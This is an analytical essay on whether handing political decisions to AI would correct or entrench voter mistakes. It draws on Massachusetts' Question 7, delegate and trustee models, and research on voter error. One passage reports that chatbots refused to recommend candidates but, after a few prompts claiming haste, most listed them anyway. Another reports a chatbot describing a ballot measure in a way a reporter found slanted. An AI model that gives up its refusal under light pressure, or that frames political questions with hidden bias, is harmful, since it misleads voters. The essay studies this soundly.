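# Delegating Political Decisions to AI: Does It Correct or Entrench Voter Mistakes?

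## What does it mean to delegate a political decision to AI, and what is a voter mistake?

Delegating a political decision to AI means having an AI system make a public choice, or settle most of its content, in place of voters or their elected officials. Proposals range from chatbots that help a person fill in a ballot to hypothetical systems that would write and enact laws. Much of their appeal comes from an old complaint that electorates sometimes pick policies that serve them badly, though how often they do is a disputed empirical question. The philosopher Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, cites a 2021 survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI. Support was above 75% among Chinese respondents, 40% among Americans and 31% among Britons.

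Massachusetts voters faced this kind of choice in November 2026, when Question 7 asked whether to allow single-family homes on lots as small as 5,000 square feet, about the size of a basketball court, if the lot had 50 feet of street frontage and access to public sewer and water. Towns in Massachusetts set their own minimum lot sizes, and the measure would have overridden them. The proposed law, the Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act to allow single-family homes on small lots*, would also have stopped towns from requiring a special permit for such a house in a residential district. Supporters argued that smaller lots would lower housing costs. The Massachusetts Municipal Association, which represents cities and towns, wanted zoning to stay in local hands and doubted that local water and sewer systems could handle the extra load. The measure lost by 50.64% to 49.36%, according to WHDH's *Mass.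 voters reject ballot question about single-family lot size, AP projects* (2026).

### Four forms of delegation

An AI system could have taken part in that decision in several ways. In the mildest, which is already common, a voter asks a chatbot what Question 7 would do, or how it fits his priorities, and then casts the vote himself. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, who spent hours with ChatGPT laying out his political principles and working through the races on his ballot. The chatbot offered to compare candidates by criteria he chose, and added that it should not tell him how to vote. Similarly, in Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026), Northeastern University professor Beth Simone Noveck says she wants AI to help people question their own views without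 deciding for them.

The line between advice and delegation is easy to cross. For NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), reporters asked five chatbots whom to vote for in New York races, posing in turn as a liberal, an independent and a conservative. Every chatbot refused at first. After two or three prompts, including one saying the user was in a hurry, all but Google's Gemini listed candidates who fit the stated preferences. A voter who copies such a list onto a ballot still formally decides but lets the chatbot make most of the choices, so a report on delegation has to cover advice too. A chatbot can also shape a decision less visibly, by how it describes the question. Anthropic's chatbot Claude summarized a California campaign finance measure as giving candidates more funding choices, but the Marketplace reporter, who had covered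 the topic for years, thought the measure was really about big money in politics.

An AI representative goes further and votes or argues on behalf of one particular person. The physicist César Hidalgo has proposed giving every citizen a personal bot, which they would train by answering surveys and sharing data. The bots would then negotiate with one another to draft and approve legislation. Voters could only answer yes or no to the 5,000 square feet in Question 7, but bots might have negotiated a different lot size near railway stations and no change elsewhere. Lechterman grants that laws made this way would draw on a much fuller picture of what citizens believe and want. But he doubts that politicians only process preferences, since they may also bring expertise, negotiating skill and moral judgment. A more modest version keeps the existing ballot and uses AI to choose a human proxy. *Democracy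 in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes research on AI that helps voters pass their votes to people with similar views.

AI can also work for the officials who write the policy. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues expect that AI could help policymakers use data better, but list a loss of human accountability among the dangers. The author Jamie Susskind imagines a "data democracy" in which a central system would infer what citizens want from their travel, purchases, online searches and metabolic rates, and politicians would consult the result when they legislate. In the Massachusetts case, a housing official might have asked a system which minimum lot size would add the most homes without overloading the sewers, and then put that figure on the ballot. The official would still sign the proposal,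 but if nobody in the office could check the analysis, the system would have decided most of what voters were choosing between.

In the most radical form of delegation, whatever lot size the system returned would be law. Lechterman calls this "algocracy". The AI ruler he imagines has access to citizens' preferences but decides which of them deserve weight, and it follows its own judgments about justice and the common good. This is a machine version of epistocracy, rule by those most likely to decide correctly.

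Albania seemed to take a step in this direction in September 2025, when prime minister Edi Rama presented Diella, a virtual minister for public procurement. But El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government was making Diella responsible only for processing data and giving quick answers, not for governing or final decisions. On that description, Diella belongs with the systems that assist officials, despite the ministerial title. The opposition asked whom the police would arrest if Diella made a mistake or aided a fraud, and whether it would be the programmer. Prosecutors have since placed the head of the state agency that designed Diella, and her deputy, under house arrest in a case that includes allegations of rigged tenders. The Media and Information Agency's undated government notice, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja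 Ibrahimaj*, lists using AI in procurement as an aim for the following autumn, and 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that Rama has announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni.

### Han's four categories

Sung Jun Han, a political philosopher at Vanderbilt University, offers a tidier way to sort these systems in *From Chatbots to Policy Makers* (2025). He starts from a standard model of a decision system, which takes inputs, processes them and returns an output. He requires only that the process be complex enough, and free enough of human interference, to count as AI. He then sorts the systems by whether citizens supply the inputs and whether the output is binding.

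| | Output binds | Output does not bind |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs come from citizens | Democratic decision-maker (Enlightened Preference Voting) | Democratic non-decision-maker (ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude) |
| Inputs do not come from the citizenry | Non-democratic decision-maker (Multivac) | Non-democratic non-decision-maker (Fitbit, YouTube's algorithm) |

In Isaac Asimov's story "Franchise", a supercomputer called Multivac questions a single American, the most representative voter in the country, and determines the election from the answers. Under Enlightened Preference Voting, a proposal for real elections, every citizen would state a preference on election day, take a test of political knowledge and give some background information. A procedure fixed in advance would then calculate what the citizens would want if they were fully informed. This calculation could change the result of a close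 vote. On Question 7, a correction of about two thirds of a percentage point towards yes would have reversed the result.

Han thinks that only democratic non-decision-makers and certain limited kinds of democratic decision-maker are compatible with self-government and political equality. Whether he is right is a question of legitimacy. His scheme is useful as a classification, but it has two weaknesses. First, citizens supply only part of what goes into a chatbot. NPR reports that campaigns now write material specifically so that chatbots will pick it up and repeat it. AI companies also do not disclose how they train their commercial models. ChatGPT's inputs are therefore democratic only in the sense that a citizen types the question. Second, the boundary of "binding" is unclear, because a hurried voter may follow the chatbot's list even though no law obliges him to.

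### Delegates and trustees

Han's table doesn't specify what an AI should do with a citizen's inputs. The AI could try to do what the citizen would do, or what is best for the citizen. Political theorists have argued for centuries about the same choice for human representatives. A representative who follows the delegate model does what constituents would choose, while one who follows the trustee model uses his or her own judgment of what is best for them.

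Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, apply the distinction to AI and trace it to two eighteenth-century sources. James Madison, in the *Federalist Papers*, defined representative government as the delegation of government to a small number of citizens elected by the rest. His definition leaves open whether representatives must obey voters. His warning that "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm" is more useful here, because anyone who relies on a representative's judgment risks that judgment being poor. Edmund Burke defended the trustee model in his 1774 speech to the electors of Bristol, telling them that a representative owes voters his judgment and that "he betrays, instead of serving you, if he sacrifices it to your opinion". Some political systems have written the delegate model into their rules through an imperative mandate, which lets voters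 instruct their representatives and dismiss those who disobey. Most representative democracies do not bind representatives to voters' instructions.

In an AI system the two models become two different computations. A delegate AI predicts. It takes what it knows of a person and estimates how that person would vote on Question 7, and the test of success is whether the prediction matches the vote. Researchers call this behaviour cloning. A trustee AI evaluates. In one version that Fulay and colleagues use, a language model scores how well a yes and a no would each serve the person in the short term and in the long term, and then combines the scores:

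U(yes) = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

The system computes U(no) in the same way and votes for the option with the higher score. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the short term counts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a yes on Question 7 scores 40 for a suburban homeowner in the short term, because of construction next door, and 70 in the long term, because her children could afford to live nearby. A no scores 60 in the short term and 50 in the long term. If α is 0.8, yes comes to 46 and no to 58, so the trustee votes no. If α is 0.2, yes comes to 64 and no to 52, so the trustee votes yes. The homeowner and the forecast are the same in both cases, and the vote changes only because someone chose a different α.

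Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that defining what it means to act in a person's best interest is "inherently normative". A delegate AI avoids that problem, but if the homeowner believes something false about the measure, a faithful copy of her vote will reflect that belief.

The distinction between delegate and trustee applies to all four forms of delegation. A chatbot advises like a delegate when it lists candidates who match a user's stated views, and like a trustee when it urges the user to think about the next thirty years. Officials can likewise ask a system what the public wants or what it needs, and the two questions will often produce different policies.

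### Errors about means and disputes about ends

A voter mistake is a collective choice that serves the voters' interests worse than an available alternative, by a stated standard of interest. The definition covers collective choices because one person's confusion seldom changes a result, and it compares them only with alternatives that could have been enacted. Injustice to a minority or a neighbouring country is a serious but separate problem, since a majority can commit it while choosing well for itself.

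Some disagreements over a policy are about means, or what the policy would do. Before the vote, Tufts University's *Starter Home Question Would Modestly Boost Home Construction* estimated that Question 7 would probably add about 750 new homes a year, with a plausible range from 350 to 1,200. That would have raised single-family construction by about 15% and overall housing development by about 5%. Someone who voted yes because they expected tens of thousands of new homes a year was therefore probably wrong about means. So was someone who voted no to keep small lots out of a hill town without sewers. The measure did not apply to many rural properties because they rely on wells and septic systems, as the reporter Sam Drysdale points out in NEPM's *Voter fatigue not evident and other key takeaways from the 2026 election* (2026). Better information could correct both beliefs, though not always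 decisively, because the Tufts analysts themselves say that their estimate depends on contestable judgments about how many owners would build, and the top of their range is more than three times the bottom.

Other disagreements are about goals. Dense urban areas backed the measure overwhelmingly, and many suburbs rejected it. Drysdale's explanation is that a young person trying to stay in Amherst faces the housing shortage every day, while a resident of a small town may worry about losing local control over development. Two such people could fully accept the Tufts estimate and still vote on opposite sides, because one cares more about affordability and the other about local control. A forecast can't settle that disagreement, so an AI system that declared one vote correct would be taking a side.

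Real arguments usually mix factual claims with value judgments. When opponents called the statewide standard "one-size-fits-all", they were making a claim about how badly a single rule would fit local conditions, which someone could check, and a claim about who ought to decide, which measurement can't settle. To separate the two in practice, Fulay and colleagues sort policies by whether experts broadly agree on them. This rule is reasonable but imperfect. Climate scientists agree about what carbon emissions do, but a proposal to restrict emissions also asks people to make sacrifices now for benefits later, and expertise in climate science can't determine how much sacrifice those benefits are worth.

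The vote count on Question 7 does not show how many people on either side misjudged its effects, or whether their errors cancelled out. To call the result a mistake, a critic would need evidence of what voters believed and a standard for judging the outcome.

### Three standards of interest

The simplest standard judges a policy by whether it gives people what they now want, and the delegate model is built for this standard. It respects voters as they are, but their present wants are harder to identify than they seem. Banker & Tradesman's *Lawmakers Flash Skepticism of Starter Home Ballot Question* reported that a poll appeared to show widespread support for the small-lots idea, which the electorate later rejected. Either people changed their minds or the poll and the ballot measured different things. Behavioural data do not solve this problem. What people buy and scroll through may reflect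 their vices more than their values, as Lechterman observes, and even after due reflection people sometimes prefer things that undermine their own wellbeing.

A second standard is what people would want if they were informed and had time to reflect. Enlightened Preference Voting aims to meet this standard. So does the "extrapolated volition" that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004, under which an AI would follow the values people would hold if they knew more and had thought longer. The standard is attractive because it corrects for ignorance and is meant to follow each person's own values. But nobody can observe what an informed electorate would want, so someone has to estimate it, and the estimate may be wrong in ways that are hard to detect. Many democratic theorists would add that people work out what they want partly by arguing with one another. If they are right, an estimate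 made before people argue may describe preferences that do not yet exist.

The remaining standard is what is good for people, such as health, safety or income, regardless of what they want. By this standard, a choice can be a mistake even if voters would stand by it after full reflection. This standard is the hardest to defend, because whoever applies it must say what a good life contains and overrule people who disagree. Still, most people would accept that a town could harm itself with a policy that it knowingly preferred. The trustee model mixes this standard with the informed one, although an AI trustee could meet one and fail the other. Fulay and colleagues compare their trustee to extrapolated volition, but then have the AI estimate each voter's welfare directly.

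The same vote can be a mistake by one standard and not by another. Imagine a state whose voters reject a measure like Question 7. Most of them own their homes and like their streets as they are, so the vote served what they now want. Suppose they would have voted yes if they had known how few houses the measure would add and had thought about where their children were going to live. By the standard of what they would want if informed, the vote was a mistake. Whether it was good for them depends on what counts as good. They chose well if that is household wealth and new building would have held down the value of their houses, but probably not if it is living close to family.

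A critic who has chosen a standard still has to combine the effects on different people. New homes would matter a great deal to the few thousand households that might move into them over the years, and a little to a much larger number of neighbours. Whether the loss to the would-be buyers outweighs the relief of the neighbours depends on how one compares large effects on a few people with small effects on many, and none of the three standards covers that.

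Critics of voters often judge a vote by its effect on the voter's income. CBS News' *Massachusetts voters reject ballot Question 5* reports that 52% of voters on the same Massachusetts ballot rejected Question 5, which would have capped state revenue and refunded anything above the cap to taxpayers. A voter who stood to receive a refund and voted no gave up money, but that alone doesn't make her vote a mistake. She may have wanted the state to spend the money on other people's schools, and that preference is still her own. If she would keep it after learning what the refund was worth, her vote also meets the informed standard. Her vote is a mistake in itself only under a standard that equates a person's good with her income, and few people would judge their own lives that way. She could still have been wrong about means if she voted no to fund schools and the revenue went elsewhere, because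 she would have given up the refund without getting what she wanted.

### What the case for delegation depends on

Whether an AI system should have had a hand in Question 7 depends on whether it errs less than the voters it advises or replaces, whether it pursues the right objective, and whether people can undo its errors. The direction of errors matters as well as their number, because mistakes that lean the same way across many people do not cancel out when officials count the votes. The objective is the goal or measure by which the AI ranks policies. Pournaras and colleagues note that there is no established science for choosing it, so a system could forecast housing construction perfectly and still rank the options by something the public does not care about. As for undoing errors, Massachusetts lawmakers were already working on housing policy when Question 7 failed, and they can still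 pass some version of it if voters come to regret the result. A system with binding outputs might not allow such a correction, particularly once the people it governs have stopped checking its work.

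## How often do electorates choose against their own interests?

In 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet worked out how often a majority vote would pick the better of two options. He assumed that every voter has the same probability, p, of choosing correctly and that voters decide independently. If p is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Political theorists call this result the Condorcet jury theorem, and many arguments about the competence of electorates start from it.

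For an odd number of voters n, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways of choosing k voters out of n. Take 1,001 voters who are each right with probability 0.51. On average about 510 of them vote correctly, and the majority errs only if bad luck brings that number down to 500 or fewer. The standard deviation is about 16 votes, so such luck is fairly common, and the majority is right about 74% of the time. With 10,001 voters it is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right with probability 0.49 instead, those figures fall to about 26% and 2%.

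Elections rarely meet all the theorem's conditions. One option has to be better for the voters as a group, and there may be no such option when voters want different things, as many did over Massachusetts' Question 7. Voters have to choose the option they believe is better, and their average chance of being right has to exceed one half, although some individuals can fall below it. Their errors also have to be independent, which they seldom are among people who share newspapers, parties and neighbours.

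Suppose the 1,001 voters fall into seven blocs of 143, and each bloc copies a different newspaper. If each newspaper is right with probability 0.51, the majority is right about 52% of the time, because the votes reflect only seven independent judgments. If all 1,001 voters copy a single newspaper, the majority is right 51% of the time, the same as one voter copying that newspaper.

### Why the direction of errors matters

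A large electorate can choose the better option even when most voters are ignorant, as long as their errors don't favor one side. Suppose 100,000 of a million voters know which option is better and the other 900,000 toss a coin. The coin-tossers will split almost evenly, and chance will seldom move the margin by more than about 2,000 votes, so the informed voters decide the election. The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro similarly argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that random errors in individual opinions cancel out, leaving a collective opinion that is stable and responds sensibly to events.

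If 56% of the 900,000 uninformed voters favour the worse option, the better option receives 396,000 votes from them and 100,000 from the informed, and it loses by 496,000 to 504,000. A systematic error of this size would be hard to notice in any one voter. Tests of political knowledge therefore can't settle how well electorates choose. A researcher has to show that people are wrong in the same direction, which requires some way to determine the right answer.

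### The public and the economists

In *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure* (2002), the economist Bryan Caplan judged the public's beliefs about the economy against those of professional economists. He used a 1996 survey that asked 1,510 randomly chosen Americans and 250 economists with doctorates the same 37 questions about the economy. Many of the questions named a possible reason why the economy was not doing better, and respondents rated it as no reason (0), a minor reason (1) or a major reason (2).

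| Possible reason | Public | Economists | Gap | Gap after controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid spending is too high | 1.53 | 0.14 | 1.39 | 1.12 |
| Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.18 | 1.09 | 0.93 |
| There are too many immigrants | 1.23 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0.70 |
| Too many people are on welfare | 1.61 | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.35 |
| Taxes are too high | 1.50 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Education and job training are inadequate | 1.56 | 1.61 | −0.05 | −0.06 |

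Economists might be optimistic only because they are richer and more secure than most people, and they might also be ideologues for free markets. To test this, Caplan estimated how a typical member of the public would differ from an economist of the same income, job security, education, party, ideology, age, race and sex. The difference remained statistically significant on 31 of the 37 questions. A companion paper, *Systematically Biased Beliefs About Economics* (Caplan, 2002), rejected self-serving bias as the sole explanation and found that controlling for ideology and party, if anything, slightly widened the gap. The full set of controls removed more than half the gap on taxes and welfare, but left most of it on foreign aid and profits.

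Income had almost no effect on what people believed. After controlling for other factors, 44% of the poorest respondents and 42% of the richest thought that tax breaks for business were a major problem. Caplan takes this as evidence that people vote for what they think is good for society, and he argues that this makes mistaken beliefs more dangerous. For example, if voters misunderstand why oil prices rise, some who profit from high prices would still oppose a price cap out of self-interest, but they would have less reason to oppose it if they voted for what they thought was good for society.

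Critics can question the use of expert opinion to measure voters' mistakes. Some mistakes can be identified without experts. Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (Cato Unbound, 2006) cites a survey in which 41% of Americans named foreign aid as one of the two largest items in the federal budget, while 14% named Social Security. But it is harder to judge whether immigration or trade is holding back the economy, and economists as a group can get it wrong. Most of the economists in the 1996 survey viewed trade agreements favorably. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, later attributed about a quarter of the decline in American manufacturing jobs between 1990 and 2007 to imports from China. Trade may still have made the country richer overall, but people who feared for their jobs had recognized a risk that many experts underrated.

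Other critics dispute what the public wants. Kiewiet and Mattozzi, in *Voter rationality and democratic government* (2008), argue that voters support free trade in absolute terms, though less strongly than economists do, and blame American protectionism on interest groups. Caplan replied that they put too much weight on a single survey question. The gap between economists and the public is less controversial. According to the Richmond Fed, Paola Sapienza and Luigi Zingales compared a panel of economists with a separate survey of the public and found that the share agreeing with a statement differed by an average of 35 percentage points across 19 questions.

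Scholars also disagree about why people hold these beliefs. A single vote almost never changes an election, so a false belief about immigration does the believer very little harm. Caplan thinks people therefore indulge beliefs they find emotionally satisfying, such as the belief that foreigners are to blame. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman, in Cato Unbound's *Irrationality, or Just Plain Ignorance?* (2006), argues more simply that most people have never encountered the arguments against their economic views, and even an open-minded person can't be persuaded by an argument they haven't heard. If Friedman is right, a clear account of how trade works should change many minds, whereas Caplan's explanation implies that many people will resist it.

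Caplan himself says that the overall effect of mistaken economic beliefs on policy remains uncertain and would take much more research to estimate.

### Disaster relief and disaster preparedness

Voters can also make mistakes in rewarding and punishing governments. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) used county-level data from the five American presidential elections between 1988 and 2004 to test whether the president's party gained votes where it had spent more on disasters. They compared each county with itself over time and removed national swings. Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share in a county by about 0.77 percentage points, and they estimated that each additional vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency planning, brought no detectable gain.

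The neglect appears to be expensive. Healy and Malhotra estimate that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $7.37 of damage within a single four-year election cycle. If that protection decays at 6% a year and future savings are discounted at 4%, the dollar is worth about $15 in all. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness. Given the estimate's standard error, the savings within one cycle could be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13, though even the low end exceeds the dollar spent. The estimate is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, so the next dollar might achieve less.

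The article's title attributes voters' behavior to short-sightedness, but the results fit that explanation poorly. Voters responded to relief in much the same way whether Healy and Malhotra counted spending over three years or only in the final year before the election. In their data, relief paid directly to individuals won votes, but relief paid to local governments for work such as clearing debris did not. Rewarding only the money they received personally is a narrower failing than indifference to the future.

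*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, in which 69% would give disaster prevention priority over disaster relief and 20% preferred the reverse. Respondents who had heard arguments for both sides still favoured prevention. Respondents also judged hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. The electoral benefit to a governor of spending on prevention was 3.3 times that of spending on relief. A follow-up survey in 2023, after the Covid pandemic had faded from attention, found similar priorities.

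These samples were not random and the governors were imaginary, so Gilens and colleagues also looked at real ballots. Voters approved 82% of the disaster prevention measures that state legislatures put on the ballot, compared with 75% of all measures referred by legislatures in a similar period. The difference means little because there were only eleven prevention measures, but the high approval rate is hard to reconcile with the idea that the public doesn't care about prevention.

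The two studies are compatible. Survey respondents knew exactly what each governor had done. In a real election, a voter sees a relief cheque but cannot easily see the flood that a levee prevented. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a brief on research by Sarah Anderson and colleagues, reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about relief than about preparedness, which may add to the problem. If this reading is right, voters want prevention but fail to reward it. The resulting shortage of preparedness would be a mistake even by the simplest standard of interest, which is what people currently want.

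A more famous example of misplaced punishment has not held up as well. Sharks killed four people in New Jersey in July 1916. Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels reported that Woodrow Wilson lost about three percentage points in the state's beach counties that November, and in *Democracy for Realists* (2016) they used this as evidence that voters punish presidents for misfortunes no president could prevent. Anthony Fowler and Andrew Hall tested the claim in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?* (2018), using every fatal shark attack in American history and county returns from 1872 to 2012. They found little systematic evidence that attacks hurt the president's party. The New Jersey effect also shrank under other reasonable statistical choices, and similar apparent effects showed up in places and years without any attacks. Achen and Bartels have defended their analysis, but the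 evidence from this episode is too weak to support a general claim about voters. Healy and Malhotra's data give the idea only limited support. In their main estimates, disaster damage had no significant effect on the vote, although the estimated harm to the president's party roughly doubled when they counted only damage from the year before the election.

### What voters would choose if they knew more

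Researchers can also look for mistakes by comparing people's votes with the votes they would cast if fully informed. Richard Lau and David Redlawsk called a vote "correct" if it matched that informed choice. For *Voting Correctly* (1997), they ran mock election campaigns, let people vote, and then gave them fuller information about the candidates and a chance to reconsider. About 70% kept their original choice. They then used survey data to estimate that about 75% of voters had voted correctly in the five presidential elections from 1972 to 1988.

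When 75% of voters choose correctly, whether the right candidate wins depends on which voters make mistakes. If candidate A is the correct choice for 52% of voters and B for 48%, and a quarter of each group errs, A receives 51% and still wins. If 27% of A's group err but only 22% of B's do, A receives about 48.5% and loses, although the overall error rate is still about 25%.

Larry Bartels estimated this imbalance in *Uninformed Votes* (1996). He used surveys from six presidential elections to measure how votes varied with political knowledge among people of similar age, income, race, religion and other characteristics. He then predicted how each respondent would have voted with the highest level of knowledge. Individuals' actual and predicted probabilities of supporting a candidate differed by about ten percentage points on average. Much of that difference cancelled out when he added the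 votes together, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would have with a fully informed electorate. Those gaps are large enough to reverse a close election. Scott Althaus applied similar methods to policy questions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003) and also found that a better-informed public would hold somewhat different views.

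The simulations, like Enlightened Preference Voting, assume that an uninformed person, once informed, would think like a knowledgeable person with the same measured characteristics. This assumption is weak because people who follow politics closely may differ from others in ways that surveys don't record, and those differences may affect both what they know and how they vote.

A dispute over George W. Bush's 2001 tax cut, which gave its largest gains to the rich, shows how much such assumptions can matter. In *Homer Gets a Tax Cut* (2005), Bartels found that many people who thought the rich paid too little tax still supported the cut, and that better-informed respondents were more likely to oppose it. He attributed the plurality in favour to ignorance. Arthur Lupia, Adam Seth Levine and colleagues re-analysed the same survey in *Were Bush Tax Cut Supporters "Simply Ignorant"?* (2007). Bartels's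 model had assumed that information shifted everyone's opinion in the same direction. When Lupia and colleagues let the effect differ by party and ideology, they found that information increased support among Republicans and conservatives. More than 96% of the best-informed Republicans favoured the cut.

The reply doesn't rule out that some people were confused. A person who wanted the rich to pay more and backed the cut without knowing who gained from it may well have made a mistake about how to get what they wanted. But many conservatives wanted the tax cut, and knowing more about it made them surer. An informed electorate might have been more divided over the tax cut without rejecting it.

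### The defence of collective judgment

The evidence so far concerns individual voters' mistakes. Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, argues in *Democratic Reason* (2013) that a large and varied group can reason well even when its members do not, because they approach a problem in different ways. She relies partly on a theorem from Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 paper, *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*.

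Hong and Page imagine people searching for the best solution to a problem. One person improves a proposal until he gets stuck, then hands it to the next, and the group stops only when nobody can improve it. They assume that no individual always finds the best solution, but that someone in the wider population can improve any proposal short of it. Under these and some technical conditions, a large enough group drawn at random will almost certainly beat an equally large group of the best individual solvers, because the best solvers tend to think alike and get stuck on the same proposals.

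In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem's conclusion is close to a restatement of its assumptions. For every imperfect solution, a sufficiently large random group is bound to include somebody who can improve it, while the group of "best" solvers ends up consisting of copies of one person. On this view, the theorem gives no evidence that diverse groups do better in real life, where groups are limited in size and able people differ from one another.

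Hong and Page's model is also hard to apply to politics because voters often fail to recognize a better solution when someone presents it. The model's solvers always recognize one because they all rank solutions in the same way. If most people mistakenly believe that a price cap will end a fuel shortage, they will outvote an economist who proposes something better.

Page also stresses a more modest result about averaging estimates, which holds exactly whatever the numbers:

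(group's error)² = average of (individual errors)² − variance of the estimates

The group's error is the distance between the average estimate and the truth. Suppose a zoning reform would add 10,000 homes. If one voter guesses 6,000 and another 14,000, their average is exactly right. If they guess 14,000 and 22,000, they disagree just as much, but their average is 8,000 too high. Averaging removes the part of the error that differs between people and leaves the part they share. The same holds for experts, whose shared training can give them the same blind spots. Landemore's case is therefore strongest where voters bring separate information to a problem, such as which local roads flood, and weakest where nearly everyone starts from the same misconception.

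### Are knowledgeable citizens better judges?

Giving more weight to informed voters could reduce mistakes caused by ignorance, but better-informed people may also be more stubborn. Caplan's survey seems to support giving them more weight. After he controlled for other characteristics, 69% of the least educated respondents saw excessive immigration as a major economic problem, compared with 26% of the most educated. However, the philosopher Adam Gibbons (2022), in *Is Epistocracy Irrational?*, reviews psychological research in which people who know more about politics are more partisan, seek out arguments for their own side and look harder for faults in opposing ones. Party loyalty is often part of how such people see themselves, so they have a reason to defend it, and their knowledge helps them do so skilfully.

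Gibbons defends epistocracy against this evidence, first by arguing that the studies set too low a bar for counting people as knowledgeable. In the best-known experiments, by Charles Taber and Milton Lodge, people met it by scoring in the top half on 17 questions about matters such as how Congress overrides a veto. An Italian study used three questions. Neither test would identify somebody with a serious command of economics or public health. Gibbons concedes that this objection leaves the reasoning of real experts largely untested and so doesn't show that they are less biased.

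He also points out that interest in politics may produce both the knowledge and the bias. If so, teaching voters more facts would not necessarily make them more dogmatic. Taber and Lodge found that the less knowledgeable people in their sample held views just as extreme as those of the most knowledgeable, so ignorance does not guarantee moderation. Gibbons's remaining argument is that an open mind is no virtue when the evidence is misleading. This is true but less helpful, because people defending a mistake also think the evidence against them is misleading.

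Some of the evidence for sophisticated bias has weakened since then. Dan Kahan and colleagues had reported that people who were good with numbers were more likely to misread data that contradicted their politics. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand tested this on a large probability sample of Americans and found no such link (*No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, 2023). Skill with numbers differs from political knowledge, so the wider dispute remains open. Knowledge probably improves beliefs about simple facts and some questions of cause and effect, but it is much less clear that it makes people judge more fairly when their own party has a stake.

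### Which errors are well established?

None of this research measures how often electorates choose against their own interests. That would require a list of public decisions, a standard for judging voters' interests in each, and a sound estimate of what the rejected alternative would have done. The studies measure beliefs, votes and rewards, and the link from those to harmful policy is usually inferred.

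Within that limit, the best-established error is widespread ignorance of checkable facts. On some of these, such as the size of the foreign aid budget, people's errors lean heavily in one direction. Large, systematic disagreement between the public and economists is also well established. How much of that disagreement comes from public error varies by question, and it is the strongest evidence of error where economists agree closely and the question is about what a policy does. The simulations of informed votes add good evidence that individual errors do not fully cancel out, although the estimated size of the remaining error depends on a model that nobody can check directly.

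There is strong evidence that voters did not reward disaster preparedness in the American presidential elections that Healy and Malhotra studied, but this is much weaker evidence that people undervalue the future. The shark-attack evidence and the claim that ignorance explains support for the Bush tax cut are poor grounds for concluding that voters choose against their own interests. The preparedness findings suggest that an electorate can want the right policy and still get too little of it, because voters have trouble seeing which politicians delivered it.

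## When does taking a decision away from voters correct their mistakes?

Voters who cannot see the flood that a levee prevented could leave flood defence to an official who studies it full time. Societies already delegate some decisions in a similar way to courts, regulators and central banks, whose heads usually do not face elections. Such an official will correct voters' mistakes only if she knows more than they do and wants what is good for them, and exempting her from elections removes one way to ensure that she acts in their interest. Economists have modelled this trade-off in detail for human officials, and much of their work also applies to an AI system in the same post.

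### A model of politicians and judges

In *The Politician and the Judge* (2004), the economists Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole compare three ways of making a public decision. Voters can decide by referendum, leave the choice to a politician who must stand for re-election, or leave it to a "judge", the paper's term for any official who keeps her post whatever she decides.

The model has two periods. In each one, somebody has to choose between two policies, one of which is better for voters. Voters aren't sure which it is, but the policy they favour is the better one with probability p, which is above one half. (In the jury theorem, p applied to a single voter, whereas here it applies to the electorate's shared opinion.) This probability tends to be low for technical questions and higher for familiar ones, including those that depend mostly on basic values.

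The official knows which policy is better. With probability π she shares the voters' goals and wants that policy, and otherwise she wants the other one. Voters can't observe her goals. They gain one point for each correct decision, and there are two decisions, so the most they can get is 2.

A referendum always picks the popular policy, so voters can expect 2p points. A judge does what she wants in both periods, so voters can expect 2π.

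Suppose a politician cares more about staying in office than about enacting the policy she prefers, and voters won't find out before the election whether her first decision was right. She will then choose the popular policy even when she knows it is wrong, because rejecting it would make voters doubt her goals. Maskin and Tirole call this pandering. Her first decision is right with probability p, and voters learn nothing about her from it, since a politician with bad goals would have done the same. After the election she has no more votes to win, so she does what she wants, which is right with probability π. Over the two decisions, voters can expect p + π right ones on average.

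The judge does better than the pandering politician when 2π > p + π, or π > p. This means an unaccountable official does better whenever she is more likely to share the public's goals than the public is to be right about the policy. If π is 0.7 and p is 0.6, the average number of correct decisions is 1.4 under the judge, 1.3 under the politician and 1.2 under a referendum. If the values are swapped, the averages are 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4. The pandering politician is never the best choice, because she makes one decision the way voters would and the other the way a judge would.

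| Who decides | Expected correct decisions | π = 0.7, p = 0.6 | π = 0.6, p = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
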